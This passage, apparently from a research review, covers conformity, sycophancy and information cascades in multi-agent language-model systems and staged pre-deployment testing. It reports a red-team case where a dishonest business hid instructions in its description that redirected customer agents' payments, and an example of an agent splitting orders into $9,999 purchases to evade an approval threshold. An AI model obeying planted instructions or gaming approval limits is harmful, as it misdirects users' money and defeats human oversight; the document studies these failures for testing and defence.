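Another possible cause is training that rewards agreeable answers. Developers often train models on people's ratings, and people tend to give higher ratings to answers that match their own views. This can make models sycophantic towards users, and the sycophancy might extend to other agents. Zhu and colleagues found that adding a different wrong answer to the prompt made models conform less to peers and also made Llama-3-8B less sycophantic, reducing how often it adopted a user's false belief from 25% to 12%.

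But Zhu and colleagues also found that models trained to follow instructions conformed less than their base versions. The base Llama model adopted users' false beliefs 63% of the time, compared with 25% for the instruction-trained version. If later training were the main cause of conformity, we would expect the instruction-trained version to conform more. Soffer and colleagues add that a general habit of agreeing wouldn't explain why models agree less with Group Green than with unlabelled peers.

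Repetition alone may be enough to sway a basic model, because another C is a likely continuation of a list of seven Cs. This would fit Hu and Qu's finding that repeated statements change answers even when they aren't attributed to anyone.

An agent can also change its answer while its internal activity still reflects the old one. *Silent Dissent* (2026) looked for traces of the original answer in agents that had given in to a majority. By its main measure, the trace was strong in Qwen3.5-4B, which gave in 8% of the time, and almost absent in a Llama model that gave in 90% of the time. Models between these two rates showed no clear pattern, so the strength of the trace doesn't reliably predict how often a model gives in.

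Studies disagree on whether confident wording makes peers more persuasive. Zhu and colleagues found that it did. In Hussain and Nielbo's tests, at least 21 of the 23 models were less likely to follow peers who expressed certainty than peers who simply stated an answer. On SimpleQA, conformity was 58.3% when peers expressed certainty, 71.0% when they simply stated an answer, and 74.2% when they also gave a one-line reason. The studies used different models and wording, and either could explain the disagreement.

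### Remedies and their costs

Most remedies tested on single agents change the prompt. Zhu and colleagues found two such changes that reduced conformity. One added a "devil's advocate", an extra peer with a different wrong answer. The other replaced the list of peers' answers with a one-sentence summary, so that the prompt repeated the wrong answer less often.

Weng and colleagues instructed models to think independently, or asked them to double-check their answers. With double-checking, Llama 3 70B kept 68.5% of its right answers in both the trust and doubt tests, up from 28.6%. But Qwen2 72B became more likely to adopt a wrong answer from previously reliable peers, and its error rate in the trust test rose from 30.5% to 45.0%.

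A method that makes an agent resist wrong peers may also make it reject correct ones. Hussain and Nielbo measured both effects for these four methods and two of their own. The table shows the changes on MMLU in percentage points.

| Method | Right answers kept when peers were wrong | Wrong answers corrected when peers were right |
|---|---|---|
| Devil's advocate | +1.5 | −3.7 |
| Summary of peers' answers | +5.1 | −5.8 |
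| Instruction to think independently | +4.5 | −9.5 |
| Double-checking | +7.9 | −15.3 |
| Instruction to judge on the merits | +4.9 | −10.7 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | +2.6 | +2.2 |

Double-checking saves about 8 right answers in every 100 cases where the agent is right and its peers are wrong, but loses about 15 corrections in every 100 cases where the reverse is true. It therefore improves accuracy only if the first situation is at least about twice as common as the second. When peers are as capable as the agent and make independent mistakes, a unanimous group is usually right, so double-checking would lower accuracy. It makes more sense when the peers may all have copied the same mistake.

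Reasoning was the only method that improved both figures, although neither overall gain was statistically significant. The benefit came from 20 subjects, such as mathematics and physics, where a model can work out the answer. In those subjects, models kept 7.2 points more of their right answers and corrected 9.6 points more of their wrong ones. Reasoning made little difference in subjects that depend on memory. On SimpleQA and the hard science questions, reasoning helped models resist wrong peers but made them less likely to accept right ones.

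An agent seems to need evidence that doesn't come from its peers to resist them, such as a calculation it can complete. Hussain and Nielbo expect that looking up a fact or using a tool would help where reasoning can't, but they haven't tested this. In their experiments, a peer with the right answer also reduced conformity on MMLU from 22.8% to 15.3%. The devil's advocate, which gave a wrong answer, made 14 of the 23 models less resistant. A developer can't deliberately add a correct dissenter without already knowing the answer.

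Soffer and colleagues recommend having each agent commit to an answer before it sees anyone else's. The system can then take a vote that conformity hasn't influenced. Letting the agents read one another's answers afterward is worthwhile only if it corrects more mistakes than it introduces.

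## Whether discussion improves on a simple vote

Multi-agent debate is a popular method in which agents read one another's answers and revise their own. Each agent first answers the question alone. In the next round, it receives the question again with its peers' responses and writes a new answer. After a set number of rounds, the system usually takes a majority vote on the final answers.

In 2023, Du and colleagues introduced an influential method for discussion between agents and reported that it beat a single agent on school mathematics problems. Gao and colleagues later found almost no such gain with a newer model.

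A debate includes a vote among several agents, so comparing it with a single agent can't show whether any improvement came from the discussion or from the extra answers. A fairer test compares a vote on the agents' opening answers with a vote on their final ones.

### What discussion can add

A vote gives every answer the same weight, regardless of the evidence behind it. Suppose five agents check an invoice, and four approve it because the total adds up. The fifth rejects it because the hourly rate exceeds a cap in the contract. A vote approves the invoice by four to one, but in a discussion the fifth agent can quote the clause and the others can look it up.

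Discussion often has a chance to correct a wrong vote. On the questions about Colombian law, at least one model usually had the right answer even when the vote was wrong. Some of those right answers were probably lucky guesses, but a discussion that brought out the best-supported answer could correct some of the errors.

The case for discussion is even stronger when no agent has enough evidence alone. NTT Research's *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?* describes the Flag Game, in which each agent sees a small part of a hidden flag and the group has to name the country. An agent that sees only a patch of red mostly has to guess, so a vote without discussion would mostly count guesses. In one run, 16 agents reached the right answer together, but a group of 64 split between two countries. The larger group had more evidence for the right flag but also more support for another one.

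People can benefit from seeing one another's choices even when nobody has extra evidence. In *Learning Through Imitation*, Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues (2026) gave participants access to a public set of data and, in one version of the experiment, also showed them what others had chosen. Participants made the best choice more often when they could see others' choices, although those choices contained no useful information beyond the data.

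### Information cascades

Copying can also keep a group from using what its members know, even if they all reason well. Banerjee and, separately, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch published models of this in 1992. *Herd Behavior* (2025) connects their work to groups of language-model agents.

In a simple version, agents choose between options A and B one after another. Each has a private clue that points to the right option two-thirds of the time, and can see the earlier choices but not the clues behind them.

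The first agent follows its clue. The second does too, because even if its clue conflicts with the first agent's choice, the evidence is only balanced, and we can assume that an agent then trusts its own clue. Suppose both choose A. Each choice doubles the odds in favour of A, so the third agent starts with odds of four to one. If its own clue points to B, the odds fall to two to one, and A is still the better choice. The third agent therefore chooses A whatever its clue, so its choice gives the fourth agent no new information. The fourth agent and all later agents are in the same position, so they choose A too.

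This is an information cascade. Unlike in the example of the misread sales chart, every agent here has its own evidence and reasonably sets it aside.

The first two agents are both wrong one time in nine (1/3 × 1/3), and everyone after them then chooses wrongly. They are both right four times in nine. Otherwise they disagree, their choices cancel out, and the process starts again with the next pair. A long line of agents therefore ends up wrong about 20% of the time, however many join it. A majority vote on 11 independent clues would be wrong only 12% of the time, and that error rate would keep falling as the group grew.

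The third agent loses no accuracy by following the first two. It is wrong 7 times in 27, exactly as often as a majority vote on three clues. Later agents do lose accuracy compared with a vote on all the clues. If the first two agents agree, the eleventh agent's choice depends only on their two clues, and the other nine go unused.

The problem disappears if agents pass on their clues instead of their choices, because the eleventh agent can then count all 11 clues. Agents in a debate can share their clues, and they answer at the same time, so the model fits agents that answer one after another better than it fits a debate.

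Agents may still fail to use everything they receive. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (Liu, Zhang and Xiong, 2026) models agents with limited attention, which take in only part of what others write. When attention is narrow, the amount of independent information the group pools stays below a fixed limit, however many agents join. In the model, broad attention restores the benefit of a large group, but only if every link runs both ways and every agent has the same number of links. An orchestrator with several workers would not meet these conditions.

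### Why expected belief may stay constant

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) offer a different argument against discussion, which applies even when all the agents speak at once. They represent an agent's belief as a number of points for each possible answer. An agent with six points for the right answer and four for a wrong one gives the right answer 60% of the time. After each round, the agent adds one point for every answer it read, including its own.

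Suppose five agents all start with this belief. On average, three of their five answers are right, so each agent's points for the right answer go from 6 out of 10 to 9 out of 15, which is still 60%. If all five happen to be right, belief rises to 11 out of 15, or 73%. If only one is right, it falls to 7 out of 15, or 47%. The possible gains and losses balance exactly. If an agent has *a* points for the right answer out of a total of *A*, and reads *n* answers, its expected new belief is

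(a + n × a/A) / (A + n) = a/A.

Choi and colleagues prove that belief in the right answer is a martingale throughout the debate, meaning that its expected value after each round equals its value before that round. Discussion alone therefore doesn't make the average agent more likely to be right.

If discussion leaves the agents' average belief in the right answer unchanged, it can make a final vote less accurate than a vote on their opening answers. Suppose five agents choose between two answers, each is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. A majority vote on their opening answers would be right 68% of the time. Discussion keeps each agent's average accuracy at 60% but makes their answers more alike, so a vote at the end improves less on a single agent's accuracy. If the agents talked until they always agreed, the group would be right only 60% of the time.

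The proof assumes that agents give every answer the same weight, whatever reasons come with it. An agent that can recognise a valid calculation should give it more weight than an invalid one, which would raise its expected belief in the right answer. That belief would fall if the agent found confident nonsense persuasive. The example also assumes that all the agents start with the same belief, so none of them knows more than the rest.

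*Physics of Agents* (Zou, 2026) provides evidence that agents do give some answers more weight than others. In more than 10,000 groups of agents that exchanged messages and revised their opinions, discussion improved accuracy on mathematics questions, and agents with the correct answer influenced the others most. On political statements, which have no correct answer, discussion often moved groups toward the political right. Neither result would be expected if opinions drifted without direction.

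In Hao and colleagues' experiment with copies of GPT-4o, by contrast, peers turned wrong answers into right ones only slightly more often than they did the reverse. Discussion may help more with mathematics because agents can check each other's working more easily than they can check a remembered fact.

Agents gain less from discussion when they are similar. Estornell and Liu (2024) argue that debate among similar models tends to converge on the majority opinion, including any misconception that most of them share. From 12,804 runs on three benchmarks, Shehata and Li (2026) report that in groups dominated by related models, adding agents to reason about the problem made wrong lines of work more stable instead of making the right answer more likely. They call this a law, which is too strong a term for a result from 36 experiments.

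### Debates and votes on the same questions

Choi and colleagues tested their argument with groups of five agents on seven question sets, ranging from arithmetic to professional medicine. In a decentralised debate, every agent read all the others' responses; in a sparse debate, each read only some of them; and in a centralised debate, one agent combined the responses in every round. The table shows average accuracy.

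| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 72.0% | 62.0% |
| Vote on opening answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Decentralised debate, two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Decentralised debate, five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Sparse debate, two rounds | 73.3% | 69.9% |
| Centralised debate, two rounds | 65.5% | 60.9% |

Voting had the highest average with both models, but its lead with Qwen came entirely from arithmetic, where the vote scored 99% and the two-round decentralised debate scored 76%. Over the other six sets, Qwen's debate averaged 73.4% and its vote 73.2%. With Llama, voting was still about 2.5 points ahead when arithmetic was excluded.

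Qwen's arithmetic score fell further, to 67% after three rounds of debate, compared with 81% for a single agent. Constant belief doesn't explain such a large fall. Agents seem to have abandoned correct answers during the discussion, even though we might expect them to spot one another's mistakes in arithmetic.

Both models are small and about two years old. Choi and colleagues also tried the larger Qwen2.5 32B, which did better in debates, but voting still accounted for most of the improvement over a single agent.

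Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, used a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, to forecast 100 events from Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. All were decided after the model's training data ended. They gave five arrangements the same tools and turned off web search.

They scored forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% gives a score of 0.25. Part of the score, called resolution, measures how well forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't, and higher resolution is better.

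| Arrangement | Brier score | Resolution | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline of three stages | 0.153 | 0.109 | $0.36 |
| Three independent forecasts, combined | 0.159 | 0.110 | $0.10 |
| Orchestrator with specialists | 0.162 | 0.112 | $0.31 |
| Debate over two rounds | 0.170 | 0.100 | $0.23 |
| Discussion until forecasts nearly match | 0.181 | 0.094 | $0.10 |

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov had predicted several of the failures. They expected that debate would suppress minority views, and that requiring agreement would anchor agents on a prominent early proposal or on the market's price. These two arrangements did have the lowest resolution. The researchers also expected that the later stages of a pipeline would build confidently on a bad first stage, but the pipeline had the best score of the five arrangements, apparently because its first stage was adequate.

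The scores are consistent with the predictions about debate and consensus, but they do not show that any particular agent gave up a correct view. For evidence that agents do this, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov cite *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* by Wynn and colleagues (2025), which documents how pressure to agree in a debate can suppress a correct minority.

The differences could also be due to chance. None of the ten pairwise comparisons was statistically significant, and the smallest p-value was 0.075. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov estimate that confirming that forced agreement does worse than the other arrangements would take about 500 events, and confirming that debate does worse than independent forecasts would take roughly 2,000 or more. The debate did, however, cost more than twice as much as combining independent forecasts.

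The agents in this experiment all had access to the same market data, and those in Choi and colleagues' experiment all had the same question. This makes the comparisons fair, because a group with more information should do better however it is organised. But it also leaves the agents with little evidence to exchange, so neither experiment tests discussion between agents with different information, where it should help most.

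### Herding without a discussion

Agents can lose their independence just by seeing a running total of earlier choices. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested this on 13 models by adapting Music Lab, an experiment in which people chose songs to download.

The researchers used 48 newly generated songs, so no model could have learned from its training data which were popular. Each agent saw all the titles, picked four, read their lyrics and chose which of the four to recommend. For each model, 1,440 agents did this without seeing anyone else's recommendations. Other agents, in 16 separate groups of 720, took turns and saw how many recommendations each song had so far. Half of the groups saw the titles in random order, and the other half saw the most recommended songs first.

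When the researchers randomly split the groups that saw no counts in two, the halves recommended each song about equally often. Groups that saw counts favoured different songs even when they ran on the same model. The first 30 agents' recommendations predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal to independent agents did. This held for 12 of the 13 models when titles were in random order, and for all 13 when titles were in order of popularity.

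To measure how far each group moved from independent judgement, Hashemi and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ p × log(p/q),

where *p* is a song's share of recommendations in the group, *q* is its share among independent agents, and Σ adds up the results for all the songs. D is zero if the shares match. On average, the models' divergence was about nine times that of people in Music Lab when titles were in random order, and four times when popular songs came first. Models designed to reason before answering diverged less, and GPT-5 came close to the human level when popular songs came first. Music Lab's participants heard real music and chose what to download, so the comparison with people is loose.

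People's choices in Music Lab gradually moved back towards the more appealing songs, but the models' choices did so less. The experiment's design may contribute to this, because an agent can't recommend a song it hasn't picked to read, however good the lyrics are. Because a song has no correct rating, the experiment measures how far agents move from what the same model would choose independently, not how often they make mistakes.

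The closest workplace parallel is a list of candidates, documents or possible bugs that agents review one after another. If each agent sees how many others have endorsed an item, the early endorsements may decide which items later agents examine.

### Remedies for groups

The best-supported remedy is to vote on the answers agents give before they see one another's, as Soffer and colleagues recommend. Choi and colleagues' results directly support this, and Hashemi and colleagues' independent groups show how stable such judgements can be. Having agents answer first is not enough if the system counts only their later answers. In *Phantom Consensus* (2026), agents running on nine models made private decisions and then saw ambiguous public signals from their peers. These signals could lead agents to abandon reliable private judgements and publicly settle on a result that the group didn't privately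 support.

Hiding the running total is a simple protection when agents have to act in turn. If they need to see it, listing the options in random order may help. Putting popular songs first increased divergence in 12 of the 13 models that Hashemi and colleagues tested.

Shorter debates also did better in most of Choi and colleagues' tests. Going from two rounds to five lowered the average accuracy of decentralised debates by 3.3 points with Qwen and 1.7 points with Llama. Limiting which other agents each agent reads made less difference. It lowered the two-round average slightly with Qwen and raised it slightly with Llama.

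The evidence on assigning a critic is mixed. Huang and colleagues deliberately made one agent in a programming chain faulty, then restored almost all of the lost performance by telling agents to challenge one another and adding an inspector. However, the faulty agent gave them plenty of errors to find. In Hussain and Nielbo's tests, a devil's advocate with a wrong answer made agents reject more correct advice than wrong advice. Shehata and Li's results suggest that a critic closely related to the other agents may reinforce their mistake.

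Another option is to change how much each answer counts. Choi and colleagues improved on ordinary debate by giving correct responses more influence than misleading ones, but in practice this requires some sign of which responses are correct. An agent's stated confidence might be one. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) describes a comparison of three kinds of vote by Chen and colleagues, in which weighting votes by calibrated confidence worked slightly better than the alternatives. To calibrate the stated confidence, the researchers adjusted it to match how often such answers are right.

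Asking agents to exchange evidence instead of opinions has the strongest theoretical support, because it removes the cause of an information cascade. But the receiver must be able to check the evidence, as with a quoted clause or the output of a test. Hussain and Nielbo found that agents answering short factual questions followed wrong peers slightly more often when the peers added a one-line reason.

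### When discussion pays

How much discussion can improve accuracy depends on how often the opening vote is wrong. If the vote is wrong on 20% of questions, right results outnumber wrong ones four to one, so discussion improves accuracy only if the share of wrong results it corrects is more than four times the share of right results it spoils. If the vote is wrong on 5% of questions, the ratio has to exceed 19. As agents improve, discussion therefore becomes harder to justify on questions they can already answer separately.

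An experiment could establish where the benefit of discussion comes from by varying whether the agents start with the same evidence or different parts of it, and whether they exchange only answers or the evidence as well. The researchers would record every opening answer and compare the discussion with a vote among as many separate agents as they could run on the same number of tokens. Where agents start with different evidence, the researchers would also test a single agent that has all of it, because an organisation might be able to set up one agent that way instead.

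The most informative questions would be those on which the opening majority is wrong and a minority is right. A majority vote gets these wrong, so discussion improves on it if it corrects many of them without overturning correct majorities. If discussion and voting differ as little as debates and independent forecasts did in Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's study, the experiment would need a few thousand questions to detect the difference.

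## What staged testing can find before deployment

Most of the experiments described so far used exam questions, puzzles or short chains of agents. An organisation can learn from them which failures to look for, but not how often its own system will fail on its own work. Reid and colleagues recommend finding that out by testing in stages, so that the agents' early mistakes do little harm.

### Four stages

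Testing begins with simulation and probing, in which the agents handle simplified problems in an artificial setting. They then move to a sandbox, an isolated copy of their working environment where their actions have no outside effect. In a pilot, they do a limited amount of real work under close supervision. Once the agents are fully deployed, the organisation monitors them for known failures and gives people a way to report new ones.

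Reid and colleagues describe these stages in general terms. For the supply-chain agents in the story of the misread sales chart, they might look like this.

| Stage | What the agents work on | What the company needs to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation and probing | Made-up orders and a simple model of a factory | Which mistakes spread, and whether small changes in wording alter the result |
| Isolated sandbox | Copies of real reports and ordering systems, with no power to buy anything | Whether the same failures appear with realistic data, tools and deadlines |
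| Limited pilot | Real orders for one product, with a spending limit and a manager's approval | Whether failures are as frequent as in the sandbox, including those the manager corrects |
| Monitored deployment | All orders | Whether failure rates change, and whether new kinds of failure appear |

If a result contradicts one from an earlier stage, the company should investigate before going further. For example, the procurement agent might question every tenfold order in simulation but accept such orders in the sandbox. Reid and colleagues don't set a pass mark for any stage, because an acceptable failure rate depends on how much harm a failure would do.

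Testing agents in realistic conditions can expose faults that don't appear in simplified problems. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, describes sandbox tests, run with Google, of agents that operate a computer by looking at screenshots. One agent, which tested chatbots, had difficulty copying their longer responses accurately. Another helped people apply for social assistance and often included personal details that the application didn't need. Its logs showed that it sometimes treated these details as relevant, or assumed that it had to include everything it received.

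The same document describes a limited rollout by Singapore's Government Technology Agency. When the agency introduced coding agents in October 2025, it restricted them to its own employees and to lower-risk systems, and didn't let them connect to outside tools. It added central logging and further controls before extending access to developers in other agencies.

### What makes a test valid

A test is valid if it supports the conclusion people want to draw from it. Reid and colleagues describe several ways a test can fail to do this.

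A simulation of agents coordinating a task would lack content validity if it left out conditions that the agents will meet in use, for example by giving every agent the same information and plenty of time. A test can also cover the right conditions but measure the wrong thing. Counting messages that express agreement would lack construct validity as a measure of good coordination, because agents that conform to a wrong answer also agree.

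A test has criterion validity if its scores predict the results that matter. Agents that make good progress on basic coding tasks may still fail on the harder ones they will face after deployment. A test has external validity if the behaviour it measures carries over to a different setting. An agent might act greedily in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other but both do badly if both betray. The same agent might still negotiate reasonably over a real budget.

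Consequential validity concerns the effects of relying on a test. Suppose a benchmark leaves out the most serious failure and a company uses a good score to justify deployment. The mistake costs little if the agents only draft orders for a manager, but it could cost millions if they place the orders themselves.

### Simulating the whole system

Simulation is Reid and colleagues' main tool for testing before deployment. An agent's behaviour depends on the messages it has already received, so testing with single prompts can't show how a group will behave after several rounds. A simulation runs the real agents together in an artificial environment that responds to their actions. It includes their messaging system, shared databases and any limits on what they can do. The environment might be a simple program that tracks stock and cash, or another language model that describes what happens next.

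Staged tests should give agents the same models, instructions and tools that they will have in deployment. Even a new tool or a reworded prompt can change an agent's behaviour so much that the company is effectively testing a different one. Reid and colleagues therefore suggest rewording the instructions without changing their meaning, to check that the results stay the same. Testers can then add agents, cut a communication channel or break a tool, and compare the outcome with ordinary runs.

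Every simulation simplifies something. A short one can miss habits that develop as agents adapt to one another, and one with tidy inputs can hide an agent's trouble with messy documents. Adding detail helps only up to a point. A detailed simulation of a typical factory may still differ from the one where the agents will work, and testers have to measure and match each detail they add.

### A simulated market

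*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market that Microsoft built to study agents that buy and sell. In the larger version, 100 agents shop on behalf of customers and 300 represent businesses, either Mexican restaurants or home-improvement contractors. Each customer wants one to three items, plus one or two features such as outdoor seating. The customer's agent searches for businesses, asks them questions, receives offers and pays.

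These agents serve different owners, so no single organisation controls the market. But an organisation could test its own agents in much the same way.

A purchase is suitable only if it includes everything the customer wanted. The customer's gain is

U = V × F − P,

where P is the price and F is 1 for a suitable purchase and 0 for an unsuitable one. V is the value of having the need met, which the researchers set at twice the average price of the items. If the items cost $20 on average, a customer who pays $18 for a suitable order gains $22, while one who pays $18 for an unsuitable order loses $18. The sum of these gains and losses is the customers' total welfare.

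The researchers had made up all the menus and prices, so they could calculate the highest possible welfare. They compared the agents with simple rules, such as buying from the cheapest restaurant that serves the right dishes. With an ordinary keyword search, the leading commercial models beat that rule. When the search returned the three best matches directly, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible welfare. This suggests the agents lost more welfare in finding suitable businesses than in dealing with them.

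Longer lists of search results made the agents do worse. As the number of results rose from 3 to 100, customers' welfare fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning) and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents contacted only a few businesses, however many they found. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted over a hundred, but its customers' welfare still fell by about a fifth, according to Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace*, a shorter account of the study.

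The agents also tended to accept the first offer they received. Models that completed purchases chose the first offer between 60% and 100% of the time. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for businesses that respond quickly, but it was sometimes smaller. In the contractor market, GPT-4.1 chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, a ratio of 4.5. Many of the published percentages match counts out of 15, so the exact ratios are uncertain.

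Bansal and colleagues suspect the two results are connected. An agent that contacts more businesses is more likely to receive an early offer from an unsuitable one, and if it accepts early offers, it will buy the wrong thing. Separate tests of the search tool and the shopping agent could easily miss this combination. Researchers could check the explanation by making agents wait until every business has replied.

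Neither the agents nor the market in the study learned from earlier purchases, but real businesses would soon adapt to customers that take the first offer. The models tested are also more than a year old. The study is therefore more useful for showing what kinds of fault a simulation can uncover than for predicting how today's agents would shop.

### Benchmarks and red teaming

A simulation can show that a group of agents fails without showing which agent lacked a necessary ability. Benchmarks can help identify that agent. Reid and colleagues advise starting with the abilities each role requires and testing most thoroughly those that only one agent has, because no other agent can make up for a weakness in them. A general test of knowledge or mathematics may be a poor guide to whether an agent can read a sales chart, so a company may have to write its own test.

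A score also needs a baseline. Producing a workable schedule 90% of the time is encouraging for the supply-chain agents if a single agent manages 80%, but not if it manages 92%. The company can also compare the agents with human planners, or with the best possible schedule if it can be calculated. After deployment, the company can compare the system's results with its earlier ones to see whether performance is declining.

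Benchmarks mostly measure how agents perform when everything around them works, while in red teaming, testers deliberately make conditions hostile or faulty. They can insert a malfunctioning agent, as Huang and colleagues did when they tested different arrangements of agents. They can also withhold information from one agent, make a tool fail occasionally, or set a deadline that forces agents to compete for resources.

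Agents with contradictory goals can cause failures even when none of them makes a factual mistake. In an example by Reid and colleagues, one agent has to keep products in stock while another has to limit the money tied up in stock. The first agent orders more, so the second delays the orders. The first then marks every order as critical, and the second requires the finance chief's approval for anything above $10,000. The first responds by splitting its orders into purchases of $9,999. Both agents meet their targets, but the company loses its bulk discounts and has too much of some products and too little of others.

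Bansal and colleagues used red teaming to test whether a dishonest business could win customers. The business invented awards or reviews, spread fear about its competitors, or hid fake instructions to the customer's agent in its description. The hidden instructions redirected all payments to the dishonest business when the customers' agents ran on GPT-4o, but had almost no effect when they ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

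Developers with a deadline have little reason to look hard for faults. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend that red teams work independently of the developers, or that the organisation reward those teams for finding real problems.

### Repeated runs and disagreeing judges

*MAESTRO* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test suite that records agents' calls, costs and errors in one format, whichever framework the agents use. A survey the paper cites found that about 75% of teams with agents in production had no formal benchmark and instead relied on feedback from experts and users, or compared different versions in use. Ma and colleagues tried the suite on 12 example systems, running each at least 20 times. The systems used small models from 2024 and 2025.

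Repeated runs of the same system mostly used the same links between agents, but the order of the calls varied. On average, 86% of the links that appeared in either of two runs appeared in both. The longest series of calls that occurred in the same order in both runs averaged 65% of the number of calls in the longer run.

Suppose that in one run agent A calls B, B calls C, and then C calls A. In another run, the first two calls are reversed. The runs score 1 for matching links but only 2/3 for matching order. Order can matter a great deal, because an agent might form its answer before a peer's message arrives in one run and after it in another. A single successful run is therefore weak evidence that the next will succeed.

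About 75% of the failures were silent, meaning the system finished normally and returned a plausible answer that was wrong or incomplete. An alarm for crashes and timeouts would have missed these. Some of the other failures were hard to explain without the full record. In one design, an agent found the correct answer, but the planning agent kept rejecting it until time ran out.

Testers can't read every answer in a large test, so they often use a language model as a judge. Ma and colleagues gave three models the same final responses, along with the correct answers and a list of failure types. The judges often agreed on whether a response was right but disagreed about what had gone wrong. In one case, an agent replied that its tools couldn't determine which country a politician came from. GPT-OSS-120B classified this as an empty answer, while Gemini 2.5 Flash classified it as a wrong fact.

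This disagreement affects the 75% figure. The published totals imply that Ma and colleagues counted wrong facts as silent failures and empty answers as explicit ones, so a different judge could have produced a different share.

A judge can also miss a failure that isn't visible in the text. If a system repeats the correct answer in an endless loop, a judge that reads the record afterwards may mark the run as a success. Reid and colleagues recommend comparing a judge's decisions with those of human annotators before relying on it, and again whenever the judge or the system changes.

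### A test plan for the misread chart

Reid and colleagues show how a company could use these tools to look for the supply-chain failure. It would begin by testing each agent alone. The forecasting agent would be given reports with bar charts that vary in colour, scale, label position and image quality. Testers would also write the same number as "105K", "105,000" and "105 000" to see whether any format causes more errors. They would check whether the procurement and production agents detect a sudden tenfold rise in an order, and whether the logistics agent detects a shipment larger than the factory could produce.

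The testers would then run all four agents in a sandbox and insert the false figure of 105K. Reid and colleagues suggest measuring the total cost in materials, overtime and transport. The testers would also show the resulting plans to a supply-chain manager and time how long the manager takes to trace the problem to the false figure. The cost of a real error would keep growing until someone found it, so a system that is hard to investigate is more dangerous.

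A matching run with the correct figure, 10.5K, would show how much of the spending the error caused. If the agents commit $0.8 million with the correct figure and $6.8 million with the false one, the error costs $6 million. The testers should separately measure how far the error spreads by counting the agents whose output relies on the false figure. If procurement accepts it but production rejects it, the error hasn't spread far, but the order for materials may already be expensive.

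Adding smaller errors to this test would show how large an error must be before the agents question it, since an agent that questions 105K might accept 21K. The test should also include genuine tenfold increases, such as a large order from a new customer, because an agent that rejects every unusual order would stop the false figure but also reject valid orders.

To look for shared errors, the testers would give all the agents the same new cases without showing them one another's answers. The supply-chain agents have different jobs, so the cases should test a skill they all need, such as judging whether a sales figure fits past records.

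Reid and colleagues suggest comparing the answers with similarity scores. One common method converts each text into a list of numbers and measures how closely the lists match. They warn that these scores can reflect wording rather than reasoning. Two agents may appear diverse because they express the same mistaken idea in different words, or appear to agree because they use similar words for different arguments. "Order 10,500 units" and "order 105,000 units" might also score as almost identical.

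Another suggested measure is entropy, which shows how evenly the answers are divided:

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where *p* is the share of agents that give each answer. If three of five agents approve a figure and two reject it, the entropy is 0.97. If all five approve it, the entropy is zero. But it is zero whether they are all right or all wrong, so low entropy alone doesn't reveal a shared blind spot.

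Counting shared mistakes is more direct, but it requires testers to know the correct answers. Suppose two agents each get 20 out of 200 cases wrong. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong on about two cases. If they are both wrong on 12, the error correlation is (0.06 − 0.01)/0.09, or 0.56, and one agent is a poor check on the other.

To test for conformity, the testers would compare the answers an agent gives alone with those it gives after seeing its peers' work. The production agent might first estimate demand from past sales, then see the forecast and the procurement order, and answer again. The test would use the system's real agents and messages instead of the scripted peers in an Asch-style test. The peers should be right in some cases and wrong in others, and in a control run the agent would reconsider its answer without seeing their work.

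Reid and colleagues also suggest varying how many peers agree and who answers first. They caution that real situations may put subtler pressure on an agent and may not have a clearly correct answer.

The comparison could also lead to a better design. In the original story, the production agent never makes its own estimate. If it can usually spot the false figure after making one, the company could give it permanent access to the sales records.

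### Why ordinary runs miss rare failures

Suppose the company runs its system 300 times and sees no failures. If the runs are independent and the true failure rate is 1%, the chance of this result is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. The company can therefore be about 95% confident that the rate is no higher than 1%, but it can't conclude that the rate is much lower. A system that handles 1,000 orders a day could pass this test and still fail ten times a day.

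For *n* runs without a failure, the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the value of *p* for which

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

When *n* is large, this is close to 3/n.

| Runs without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Bansal and colleagues ran each market experiment five times. Five runs can reveal a large average effect but can't rule out a market-wide breakdown that happens in one run out of three. Ma and colleagues ran each system 20 times, so a system that never failed in their study could still have a failure rate of up to 14%.

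The calculation also assumes that the test cases resemble the real ones. Testers who run the system 300 times on the same clear chart learn almost nothing about how it handles blurred charts, and more runs won't help unless some of them use blurred charts.

Red teaming finds rare failures by creating the conditions that cause them. Suppose one sales report in 1,000 has a confusing label, and the system fails on 30% of those reports. The overall failure rate is 0.03%, so 300 ordinary runs have about a 9% chance of including a failure. Ten runs with the confusing label have a 97% chance of producing at least one.

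The company could not estimate from those ten runs how often the failure will happen in use. It would need to know how common confusing labels are, which it could learn by checking a large sample of its past reports. Checking reports takes much less effort than running the whole system thousands of times, but it works only for causes that someone has already thought of.

### From test results to real failure rates

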